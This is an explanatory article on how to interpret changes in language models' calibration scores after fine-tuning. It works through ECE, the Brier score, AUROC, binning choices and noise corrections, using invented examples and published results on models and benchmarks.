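# Measuring calibration before and after fine-tuning: when a changed score reflects accuracy or elicitation

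## What calibration is and what fine-tuning can change

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the model's probability that an answer is correct, and accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Developers train most models in several stages, and researchers often compare calibration before and after a stage with a single score, usually expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is 0 for perfect calibration and increases as the gap between confidence and accuracy grows. It is much harder to work out why ECE changed than to compute the change.

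Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured such a difference for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and counted the model's confidence in every option, not just the one it chose. After Meta tuned the model for conversation, its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.1%, but its ECE worsened from 0.066 to 0.167.

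Fine-tuning changed the model's weights, and with them its answers and the probabilities behind them. The prompt also changed. The original model saw each question as plain text, while the tuned one saw it inside a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the assistant's reply. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the tuned model on the plain prompt, where it had an accuracy of 68.8% and an ECE of 0.118. So about half of this model's rise in ECE came with the tuning and half with the template. That split is unusual. Across the six models in the study, tuning added an average of 0.131 to ECE and the template only 0.027. Even on the plain prompt, the two versions differ in accuracy by six points. But because the researchers scored all four options, both ECEs cover the same mix of one right option to every three wrong ones. If they had scored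 only the chosen answers, the tuned model's mix would have included more right ones than the original's.

### The stages of training

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Chat tuning turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction training on example responses, followed by preference training, which pushes the model towards responses that people prefer. Two common forms of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Ordinary task fine-tuning is narrower. A developer further trains a base or chat model on labelled examples of one job, such as sorting medical notes by diagnosis. A checkpoint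 is a version of the model saved at any point during training.

Pretraining and preference training are likely to affect a model's confidence differently, because only the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer, regardless of the relative frequency of the alternatives.

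The evidence on which stage of fine-tuning worsens calibration is mixed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the Mistral-7B base model with two versions of it, one with instruction training and one with instruction training followed by DPO. The DPO model is clearly miscalibrated, and the other two are better. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction training worsened calibration significantly and that three subsequent epochs of RLHF made no significant further difference. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the preference methods and training data differ, but "fine-tuning hurts calibration" is too coarse a summary of either.

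Results on chat tuning also don't necessarily carry over to ordinary task fine-tuning, which has a different objective and often a large effect on accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a network from scratch to sort pictures into 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss, which penalizes low probability on the true class, got worse. The network was learning to pick the right class more often while its probabilities got worse. This shows that training on a single labelled task can improve accuracy while harming calibration, although the example involves neither fine-tuning nor a language model.

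### Where the confidence number comes from

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in four main ways. Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Sampling consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

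The four measures can disagree about the same model on the same question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse. Any claim about a model's calibration therefore needs to specify which measure was used.

### The metrics on ten answers

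Every metric below needs just two things for each answer: a confidence and a verdict on whether the answer was correct. Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
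| 5 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.4 | no | 0.16 |

Six of the ten answers are correct, so accuracy is 0.60. Mean confidence is 0.72. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.12 here. A positive gap means the model is overconfident on average.

Calibration asks for more than a match of averages. In the definition that Guo and colleagues use, a model is perfectly calibrated if

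P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into confidence bins and compare accuracy with mean confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The ten answers give three points. Accuracy is 0.75 at confidence 0.9 and 0.50 at confidence 0.7. Both points are below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at those levels. At confidence 0.4, accuracy is 0.50, which is above the diagonal, so the model is underconfident there.

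ECE boils the diagram down to one number, the average absolute gap over the bins, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For the table, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. This is larger than the signed gap because the underconfident bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the signed gap but adds to ECE. Each confidence level has its own bin in this example, but with real data the choice of bins affects the result.

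The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column of the table sums to 2.52, so the Brier score is 0.252. Lower is better, and this model does slightly worse than one that gave every answer 0.5 confidence, which would score 0.25. The main reason is answer 4, which was wrong at 0.9 confidence and contributes almost a third of the total.

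Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and none of the above isolates it. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 11 of them and ties in 8, so AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all ten confidences would leave it at 0.625 but make the model badly underconfident.

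A model can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% every time, which gives it a perfect ECE. Similarly, if the model reported 0.6 for each of the ten answers, ECE would fall from 0.16 to 0 and AUROC would fall to 0.5. The Brier score would improve to 0.240 because it combines calibration and discrimination, and here the gain in calibration outweighs the loss of discrimination.

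### Two questions about a changed score

Suppose the table describes a model before fine-tuning, and ECE is lower afterwards. Whether a user can now rely on the model's confidence depends on how closely it matches the model's accuracy. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) makes the benefit of calibration precise: someone who acts on calibrated predictions as though they were correct is following the best available rule for turning predictions into actions. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the gap shrank because confidence fell or because accuracy rose.

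A model's calibration can vary with the subject of the questions. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, measured LLaMA-65B on MMLU and found a lower ECE for all 57 subjects combined than for most subjects individually, because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. The overall ECE is therefore a poor guide for someone who asks only about virology.

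Fine-tuning may also change how a model assigns confidence, or how well its confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A gain in accuracy alone is not evidence of either change. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for two models. The more accurate model may score better because it is better calibrated or simply because it makes fewer mistakes. The same is true when comparing two checkpoints of one model.

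Two possible outcomes of fine-tuning, worked out on the ten answers, show how far the questions can come apart.

| | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | +0.12 | 0.16 | 0.252 | 0.625 |
| Answer 8 becomes correct, all confidences stay the same | 0.70 | +0.02 | 0.10 | 0.212 | 0.595 |
| All answers stay the same; 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

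When answer 8 becomes correct, ECE falls by more than a third and the Brier score also improves, although the model's confidences are unchanged. The user still benefits, because those confidences are now closer to the truth. AUROC falls slightly, so it does not measure self-knowledge alone either. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), AUROC mixes task performance with how well the model monitors that performance.

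When fine-tuning changes a model's confidences but not its answers, the model really does assign confidence differently, and the user can use the new confidences without adjusting them. But the model is no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Someone with a record of the old model's results could easily have made the same correction by hand. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), for example, a user who sees enough outcomes learns that the event happens 20% of the time when the forecast is 0.4 and 80% of the time when it is 0.6, and adjusts. This kind of correction can't fix a confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, because such a confidence carries no information, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) observes.

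A result is called an "artifact" here when it shows whether a model's confidence scores can be taken at face value but is used as evidence about the model itself. The lower ECE in the second row of the table is real, but it becomes an artifact when someone cites it to show that fine-tuning taught the model to judge its own answers better.

A drop in calibration can need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the base model as highly calibrated on part of MMLU and much less so after chat tuning, while the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI measured calibration on a different test from the exams, but the equal exam results make it unlikely that a change in accuracy explains the drop. With Llama 3.1 8B, both accuracy and ECE rose. The higher ECE doesn't establish a loss of self-knowledge, because a model that separates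 right from wrong answers as well as before can still get a higher ECE if its confidences are now too high. A model that separates them less well also need not get a higher ECE. When every confidence in the ten answers became 0.6, AUROC fell to chance and ECE fell to 0. Llama's Brier score rose from 0.171 to 0.201, but that doesn't establish a loss of self-knowledge either, because the score mixes calibration with discrimination, and confidences that are too high can raise it with no loss of discrimination.

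## How accuracy alone moves the calibration score

When one of the ten answers changed from wrong to right, ECE fell although no confidence had changed, because ECE is related to the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy). If an overconfident model gains ten points of accuracy and its mean confidence stays the same, the signed gap shrinks by ten points, whatever caused the gain.

### Why ECE can't be smaller than the signed gap

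Let w be the share of answers in a bin and g the gap in that bin, mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps, Σ w|g|. Adding them up with their signs, Σ wg, gives the signed gap for the whole test, because weighting the bins by size turns the bin averages back into overall averages. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so

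|signed gap| = |Σ wg| ≤ Σ w|g| = ECE.

ECE equals the absolute value of the signed gap when all the bins err in the same direction. If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, ECE is larger by twice the smaller of the overconfident and underconfident totals. In the ten answers, the overconfident bins contribute 0.14 and the underconfident bin 0.02, so the signed gap is 0.12 and ECE is 0.16. Once answer 8 is correct, the contributions are 0.06 and 0.04, so the signed gap is 0.02 and ECE is 0.10. ECE fell by less than the signed gap because the answers at 0.7 confidence went from overconfident to underconfident.

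The inequality holds for any choice of bins, as long as each bin's confidence is the average over its answers rather than the bin's midpoint. It also bounds mean confidence when a paper doesn't report it. If a paper reports an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of 0.10, mean confidence must have been between 40% and 60%. If every bin was overconfident, it was exactly 60%.

### The same confidence for every answer

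Suppose a model reports 0.85 on every answer. All the answers then fall in one bin, and ECE is the distance between accuracy and 0.85. The Brier score is 0.15² for each correct answer and 0.85² for each wrong one, so its mean is 0.7225 − 0.7 × accuracy.

| Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3025 |
| 0.75 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1975 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |
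| 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0575 |

If fine-tuning raises this model's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75, ECE drops by more than half and the Brier score by about a third. The model still reports a confidence of 0.85 every time, so AUROC stays at 0.5.

At an accuracy of 0.95, ECE is 0.10 again, but the model is now underconfident. ECE alone can't distinguish this model from the one at 0.75. The Brier score can, but it also depends on how predictable the outcomes are, so it keeps improving as accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 even though calibration gets worse. Higher accuracy doesn't always improve the Brier score, however. For a constant confidence q, the score is q² + accuracy × (1 − 2q), so it gets worse as accuracy rises if q is below 0.5.

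### Different confidence for right and wrong answers

Most models report somewhat higher confidence when they are right. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to this case by imagining two models that differ only in accuracy. In both models, confidence on correct answers has the same distribution, with mean μ₁, and confidence on wrong answers has the same distribution, with mean μ₀. If accuracy is a, mean confidence is aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀. Subtracting a gives

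signed gap = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. When mean confidence is 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, ECE is 0.8 − 0.9a, where a is accuracy, so each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.9 points. In general, each point lowers ECE by 1 minus the difference between the two means. The effect is largest when confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, as in the constant case, and shrinks as the model separates them better.

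Suppose, for example, that the models report a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.75. They report 0.95 on three quarters of their correct answers and one quarter of their wrong ones, so their mean confidence is 0.9 on correct answers and 0.8 on wrong ones.

| Accuracy overall | Accuracy at 0.95 | Accuracy at 0.75 | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
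| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.860 | 0.260 | 0.270 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.75 |

AUROC is the same in both rows because it depends only on the two confidence distributions. The Brier score is again linear in accuracy. It falls as accuracy rises whenever the average squared error is smaller on correct answers than on wrong ones. Yang and colleagues expect most working models to meet this condition.

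The formula for ECE no longer holds once a bin becomes underconfident. In this example, that happens above an accuracy of about 0.86, where more than 95% of the answers given with 0.95 confidence are correct. At an accuracy of 0.89, the signed gap is 0 but ECE is still about 0.014, because the 0.95 bin is underconfident and the other bin is overconfident.

It is debatable whether the two models in the table have the same confidence behaviour. Yang and colleagues assume that confidence is distributed the same way in both models among right answers, and likewise among wrong answers. But calibration concerns how often a model is right at a given confidence, and that differs between the two. An answer at 0.95 is correct 82% of the time in the first model and 90% in the second. Two perfectly calibrated models with different accuracies would also break the assumption, unless their confidence separated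 right from wrong answers perfectly, because their mean confidences would have to differ by as much as their accuracies. The assumption therefore describes a model whose mean confidence changes less than its accuracy. Yang and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't claim that real models differ only in accuracy.

### Accuracy gaps and ECE gaps in real models

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the more accurate of two real models tends to have the lower ECE. They compared eight pairs of models on five tests, for a total of 40 comparisons. In three pairs, the models differ in size, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the other five, the same model answers with more or less reasoning. Across the 40 comparisons, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the ECE gap was −0.670, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.45.

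The Llama pair comes close to the constant-confidence case on FreshQA, a test of 600 factual questions. With verbalized confidence, the small model had an accuracy of 32.1% and an ECE of 0.507, while the large model had an accuracy of 49.3% and an ECE of 0.329. The large model's accuracy was 17 points higher and its ECE was 18 points lower. If every bin was overconfident, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives almost the same value for both models, 83% for the small one and 82% for the large one.

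Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, shows the opposite on the same test. Turning reasoning on raised its accuracy from 31.3% to 41.6%, but also raised its ECE from 0.376 to 0.528. The same sum suggests that mean confidence rose from 69% to 94%, which raised ECE by more than the extra correct answers lowered it.

A correlation of −0.670 leaves more than half of the variation in ECE gaps unexplained. The cells also aren't independent, since each pair appears on all five tests and some models appear in more than one pair, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests. The correlation also can't show that accuracy caused the lower ECE, since the more accurate models might also be better calibrated. To separate these two explanations, Yang and colleagues next compare models at matched accuracy.

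### Hard tests and easy tests

Accuracy also changes when the same model takes a harder test. People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have studied it since the 1970s. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) looked for it in eleven models.

They consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through the model's imperfect sense of how hard a question is, so confidence varies less than accuracy. Suppose mean confidence matches accuracy on a test where the model gets 70% right, and changes by only half a point for each point of accuracy. On a test where the model gets 40% right, mean confidence is 55% and the model looks overconfident by 15 points. At 90% accuracy, mean confidence is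 80% and the model looks underconfident by 10 points. Yet the model has no general tendency towards either error. The shared distributions of Yang and colleagues produce the same pattern, with mean confidence changing by only a tenth of a point for each point of accuracy.

Michael and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but whether they were overconfident or underconfident depended on the test. On a set of logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a mean confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, it was right 93% of the time with a mean confidence of 79%. Its accuracy was 57 points higher on the SAT questions, but its confidence was 6 points lower.

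The same LSAT problems were easy for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It got 97% right with a mean confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident. This suggests that the error depends on how hard the problems are for a particular model, not on the subject. ECE doesn't indicate whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had an ECE of 0.10 on true-or-false questions, where it was overconfident, and 0.11 on science questions, where it was underconfident.

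The tests also differ in subject and format, either of which could affect confidence. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability that the guess is close enough, so the researchers can compare the model's confidence with that probability instead of with whether a single guess was right.

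At the hardest level, within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. At the easiest, within 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the hardest level to the easiest, confidence rose by only 46 percentage points, while the probability of being right rose by 82.

Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much more than others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 1 means that confidence hardly changes as difficulty increases, and a slope near 0 means that it falls about as much as accuracy does. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models 0.73. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it behaved almost like the model that always reports the same confidence.

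Accuracy can't explain the difference in calibration between Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LifeEval. Their average scores were 53.0% and 53.8%, but their ECEs were 0.267 and 0.025.

Memory may explain part of the reasoning models' advantage, because the life tables are public. In 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, an automated judge found strong evidence that the model had used specific values from the tables. Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, almost never did so, but its slope was still only 0.18. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only responses with no sign of memorized values.

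Task fine-tuning makes a test easier for the model. The hard-easy effect therefore predicts that overconfidence will shrink after successful fine-tuning, and may turn into underconfidence, even if the training doesn't improve how the model judges its answers. Michael and colleagues compared different models and tests rather than checkpoints of one model, so their results make this likely but don't demonstrate it.

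### Falling calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is useful for testing how much of an improvement in calibration is due to accuracy, because its leaderboard lists both calibration error and accuracy for successive models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the exam, which now has 2,500 expert-level questions. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question went to human review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance.

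The leaderboard uses stated confidence and reports root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE. This metric squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. On the same bins, it is always at least as large as ECE, and therefore at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports mean confidence for four OpenAI models, so a fall in the signed gap can be split into a part from higher accuracy and a part from lower confidence. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points. The o3-mini model answered only the questions without images.

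| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | +85.0 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | +82.6 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | +58.9 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | +34.7 | 34 | 36 |

The signed gap fell by 50 points between o1 and o3. Accuracy rose by 12 points, which accounts for about a quarter of the fall, and lower confidence accounts for the rest. Between o1 and o4-mini, the gap fell by 26 points, 10 of which came from higher accuracy. o3-mini's accuracy was 5 points higher than o1's, but its confidence was also 3 points higher, which cancelled more than half of the accuracy gain's effect on the gap.

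These splits are approximate. The published calibration errors are up to 3 points smaller than the signed gaps, which is impossible if both cover the same answers and use average confidence in each bin. Rounding is too small to account for the whole difference, and Han and colleagues don't explain it.

Most of o3's improvement over o1 therefore came from a real change in its stated confidence. But o3 wasn't clearly better at judging its answers. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. The random numbers had a calibration error of 45 on o1's answers and 36 on o3's. The error was lower for o3 only because it got more answers right. o3's own confidences had an error of 34, which was not significantly better than random. They were spread almost evenly over the whole range and were not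 strongly related to accuracy.

The ranking reverses on GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems on which o1 was right 96.4% of the time and o3 96.7%. o1's stated confidence was 100% on almost every question, and its calibration error was 4. o3's mean confidence was 84%, and its error was 24. A model whose stated confidence is always near 100% will have a low calibration error on an easy test and a high one on a hard test, so neither test alone can establish which model is better calibrated in general.

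Accuracy has a larger effect on some later results. The article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) and the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* list scores by model name, and these scores match rows on the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 21.6% and a calibration error of 72, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51. Accuracy rose by about 25 points and the error fell by 21, so the extra correct answers could account for the whole improvement without any drop in confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 5 points more accurate than o3, but its calibration error was 50 and o3's was 34. Higher accuracy alone should have lowered the error, so GPT-5 probably stated higher confidence.

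The least accurate model on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89, and the most accurate has 54.8% and 39. Accuracy rises by 52 points and calibration error falls by 50, almost exactly what would happen if confidence stayed constant. The way the questions were selected exaggerates this trend. They were chosen because earlier models got them wrong, so those models were bound to score badly and to look overconfident unless they reported very low confidence. Later models didn't have this disadvantage.

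The trend is a weak predictor of any single model's calibration error, though. Five models on the Scale Labs leaderboard have accuracies between 19% and 22%, but their calibration errors range from 34 to 72. Differences in accuracy can account for only about 3 points of that 38-point range.

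## Choosing bins, sample size and which answers to count

Whoever runs the test chooses the bins, the number of questions and which answers to count, and each choice can change ECE by several points for the same model. The effect of some choices depends on the model's accuracy, so keeping them the same before and after fine-tuning doesn't always make the two scores comparable.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

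Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrower where confidences cluster. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, note that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins but don't agree on how many to use or where to place them. Work on language models varies too. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins and reports an equal-mass version as a check, while Li and colleagues use equal-mass bins throughout.

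The choice matters most when confidences are bunched together. If a model gives nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put nearly every answer in the top bin, where overconfidence at 0.99 can cancel underconfidence at 0.91. Equal-mass bins would separate the two, but they handle ties badly. Splitting the ten answers from the earlier example into two bins of five means putting one of the four answers at 0.7 in the same bin as the answers at 0.9. ECE is 0.12 if that answer is correct and 0.14 if it is wrong.

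| Bins for the ten answers | ECE |
| --- | --- |
| One bin | 0.12 |
| Two equal-mass bins | 0.12 or 0.14 |
| Two equal-width bins | 0.16 |
| One bin per confidence level | 0.16 |
| One bin per answer | 0.42 |

Merging bins cannot raise ECE, for the same reason that ECE can't be smaller than the signed gap. Gaps in opposite directions at least partly cancel in the merged bin, while gaps in the same direction add up as before. This only applies when each new bin is a union of old ones. Going from 15 equal-width bins to 5 merges them in threes, but going from 15 to 10 moves some of the edges, so ECE can rise or fall.

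Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, the error measured in bins is never larger than the true calibration error, though it can be much smaller. In their worst case, the model overestimates and underestimates equally often within every bin, so the binned error is 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured a recalibrated image classifier. Its error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

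More bins uncover more real calibration error but also add more noise, so they aren't always better. With one bin per answer, the ten answers have an ECE of 0.42, mostly because each bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1 and can't match a confidence of 0.7.

### Round numbers on the edge of a bin

Models often state their confidence in round numbers, which tend to fall exactly on the edge between two bins. Kumar and colleagues put an edge value in the lower bin, so with ten bins an answer at 0.90 is grouped with answers just above 0.80. Kängsepp and colleagues put it in the upper bin, so the same answer is grouped with answers at 0.95. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses the lower bin for language models.

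Suppose a model states only three confidences, with 100 answers at each. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

If 0.90 belongs to the lower bin, its gap cancels half of the gap at 0.85, and ECE is 0.023. If it belongs to the upper bin, nothing cancels and ECE is 0.057. The simplest way to avoid this dependence on bin boundaries is to give each stated value its own bin, provided each value has enough answers.

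### The noise floor

A perfectly calibrated model doesn't get an ECE of 0 on a finite test. If it gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.6, 30 will be correct on average, but on a particular test it might be 27 or 34. ECE counts a difference in either direction as an error, so these errors don't average out. The noise floor is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the test.

To find the floor for one bin, suppose that all n answers in it have confidence p and that each is correct with probability p. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, so accuracy in the bin has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Unless n is small, accuracy is roughly normally distributed. A normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, which gives

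expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πn)).

The floor for the whole test is the average of these expected gaps, weighted by bin size. With 50 answers in a bin, the expected gap is about 0.055 at an accuracy of 0.6 and 0.034 at an accuracy of 0.9. So if fine-tuning raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9, ECE falls by about two points even if the model is perfectly calibrated both before and after. Quadrupling the number of answers per bin would halve the floor.

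*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) points out that the floor also depends on how the answers are distributed over the bins. On a test with 500 questions and ten equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 50 answers in each bin has an expected ECE of about 0.045. If fine-tuning raises its accuracy to 0.95 and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, all 500 answers fall in one bin and the expected ECE is about 0.008. Someone who looked only at ECE would wrongly conclude that calibration had improved a great deal.

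Subtracting the floor from ECE doesn't fix this, because noise adds much less to a large gap than to a small one. If confidence in a bin of 50 answers is 0.7 and the true accuracy is 0.6, chance variation widens the gap about as often as it narrows it. The average measured gap is 0.105, only 0.005 above the true gap of 0.10. Noise therefore inflates ECE more for a well-calibrated checkpoint than for a badly calibrated one, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

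A simulation can show whether an observed ECE is larger than noise alone would produce. The tester keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, computes ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE lies within the range that covers 95% of the simulated ones, the test can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one. *Mixed neural posterior estimation* finds that its model's ECE falls inside the 95% interval for a calibrated model for every number of bins tried.

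Randomness in training adds further variation, which a simulation of the test can't capture. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier on training sets of different sizes, using several random seeds for each size. ECE didn't fall steadily as the training set grew, and the differences between sizes were about as large as the spread between seeds. The drop in average ECE from 9.6% with a tenth of the data to 4.1% with a fifth could therefore be due to chance.

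### Correcting for noise

Kumar and colleagues studied a correction that meteorologists had introduced for the squared calibration error. In each bin, the squared gap is on average larger than the true squared gap by p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy. The correction subtracts an estimate of this excess:

corrected squared error = Σ w × [g² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/(n − 1)],

where w is the bin's share of the answers, g its gap and n its number of answers. For the ten answers, the uncorrected squared error is 0.027 and the corrected one is −0.081. A true squared error can't be negative, so the result means that ten answers provide no evidence of miscalibration at all, even though their ECE is 0.16.

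The correction assumes that no bin has too small a share of the answers. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins. In their tests on image classifiers, the corrected estimate was clearly closer to the truth with 100 bins, but the results with 10 bins were mixed. The correction doesn't recover error that cancels within a bin.

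There is no equally simple formula for ordinary ECE, so Kumar and colleagues suggest a simulation. They add random noise to the observed accuracy in each bin, measure the average rise in ECE, and subtract that rise from the observed ECE. This removes only part of the noise floor. The observed accuracies of a perfectly calibrated model already contain one round of noise, and the simulation adds a second. Two equal rounds increase the typical gap by a factor of √2, so the correction removes about 41% of the floor. Kumar and colleagues call the method a heuristic, but it improved the estimates in their experiments.

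*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by using one part of the data to estimate how accuracy varies with confidence and another part to estimate the calibration error. A poor estimate of how accuracy varies with confidence can then only lower the measured error.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) chooses the number of bins from the data instead. Its monotonic sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. The method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it treats any drop as noise. If true accuracy does fall at high confidence, the sweep stops too early and the wide bins hide some of the error.

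Roelofs and colleagues justify the assumption for models trained to maximize the likelihood of the correct labels. Pretraining has this kind of objective, but preference training doesn't, and the argument doesn't cover stated confidence either. Researchers nevertheless use the sweep for language models, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

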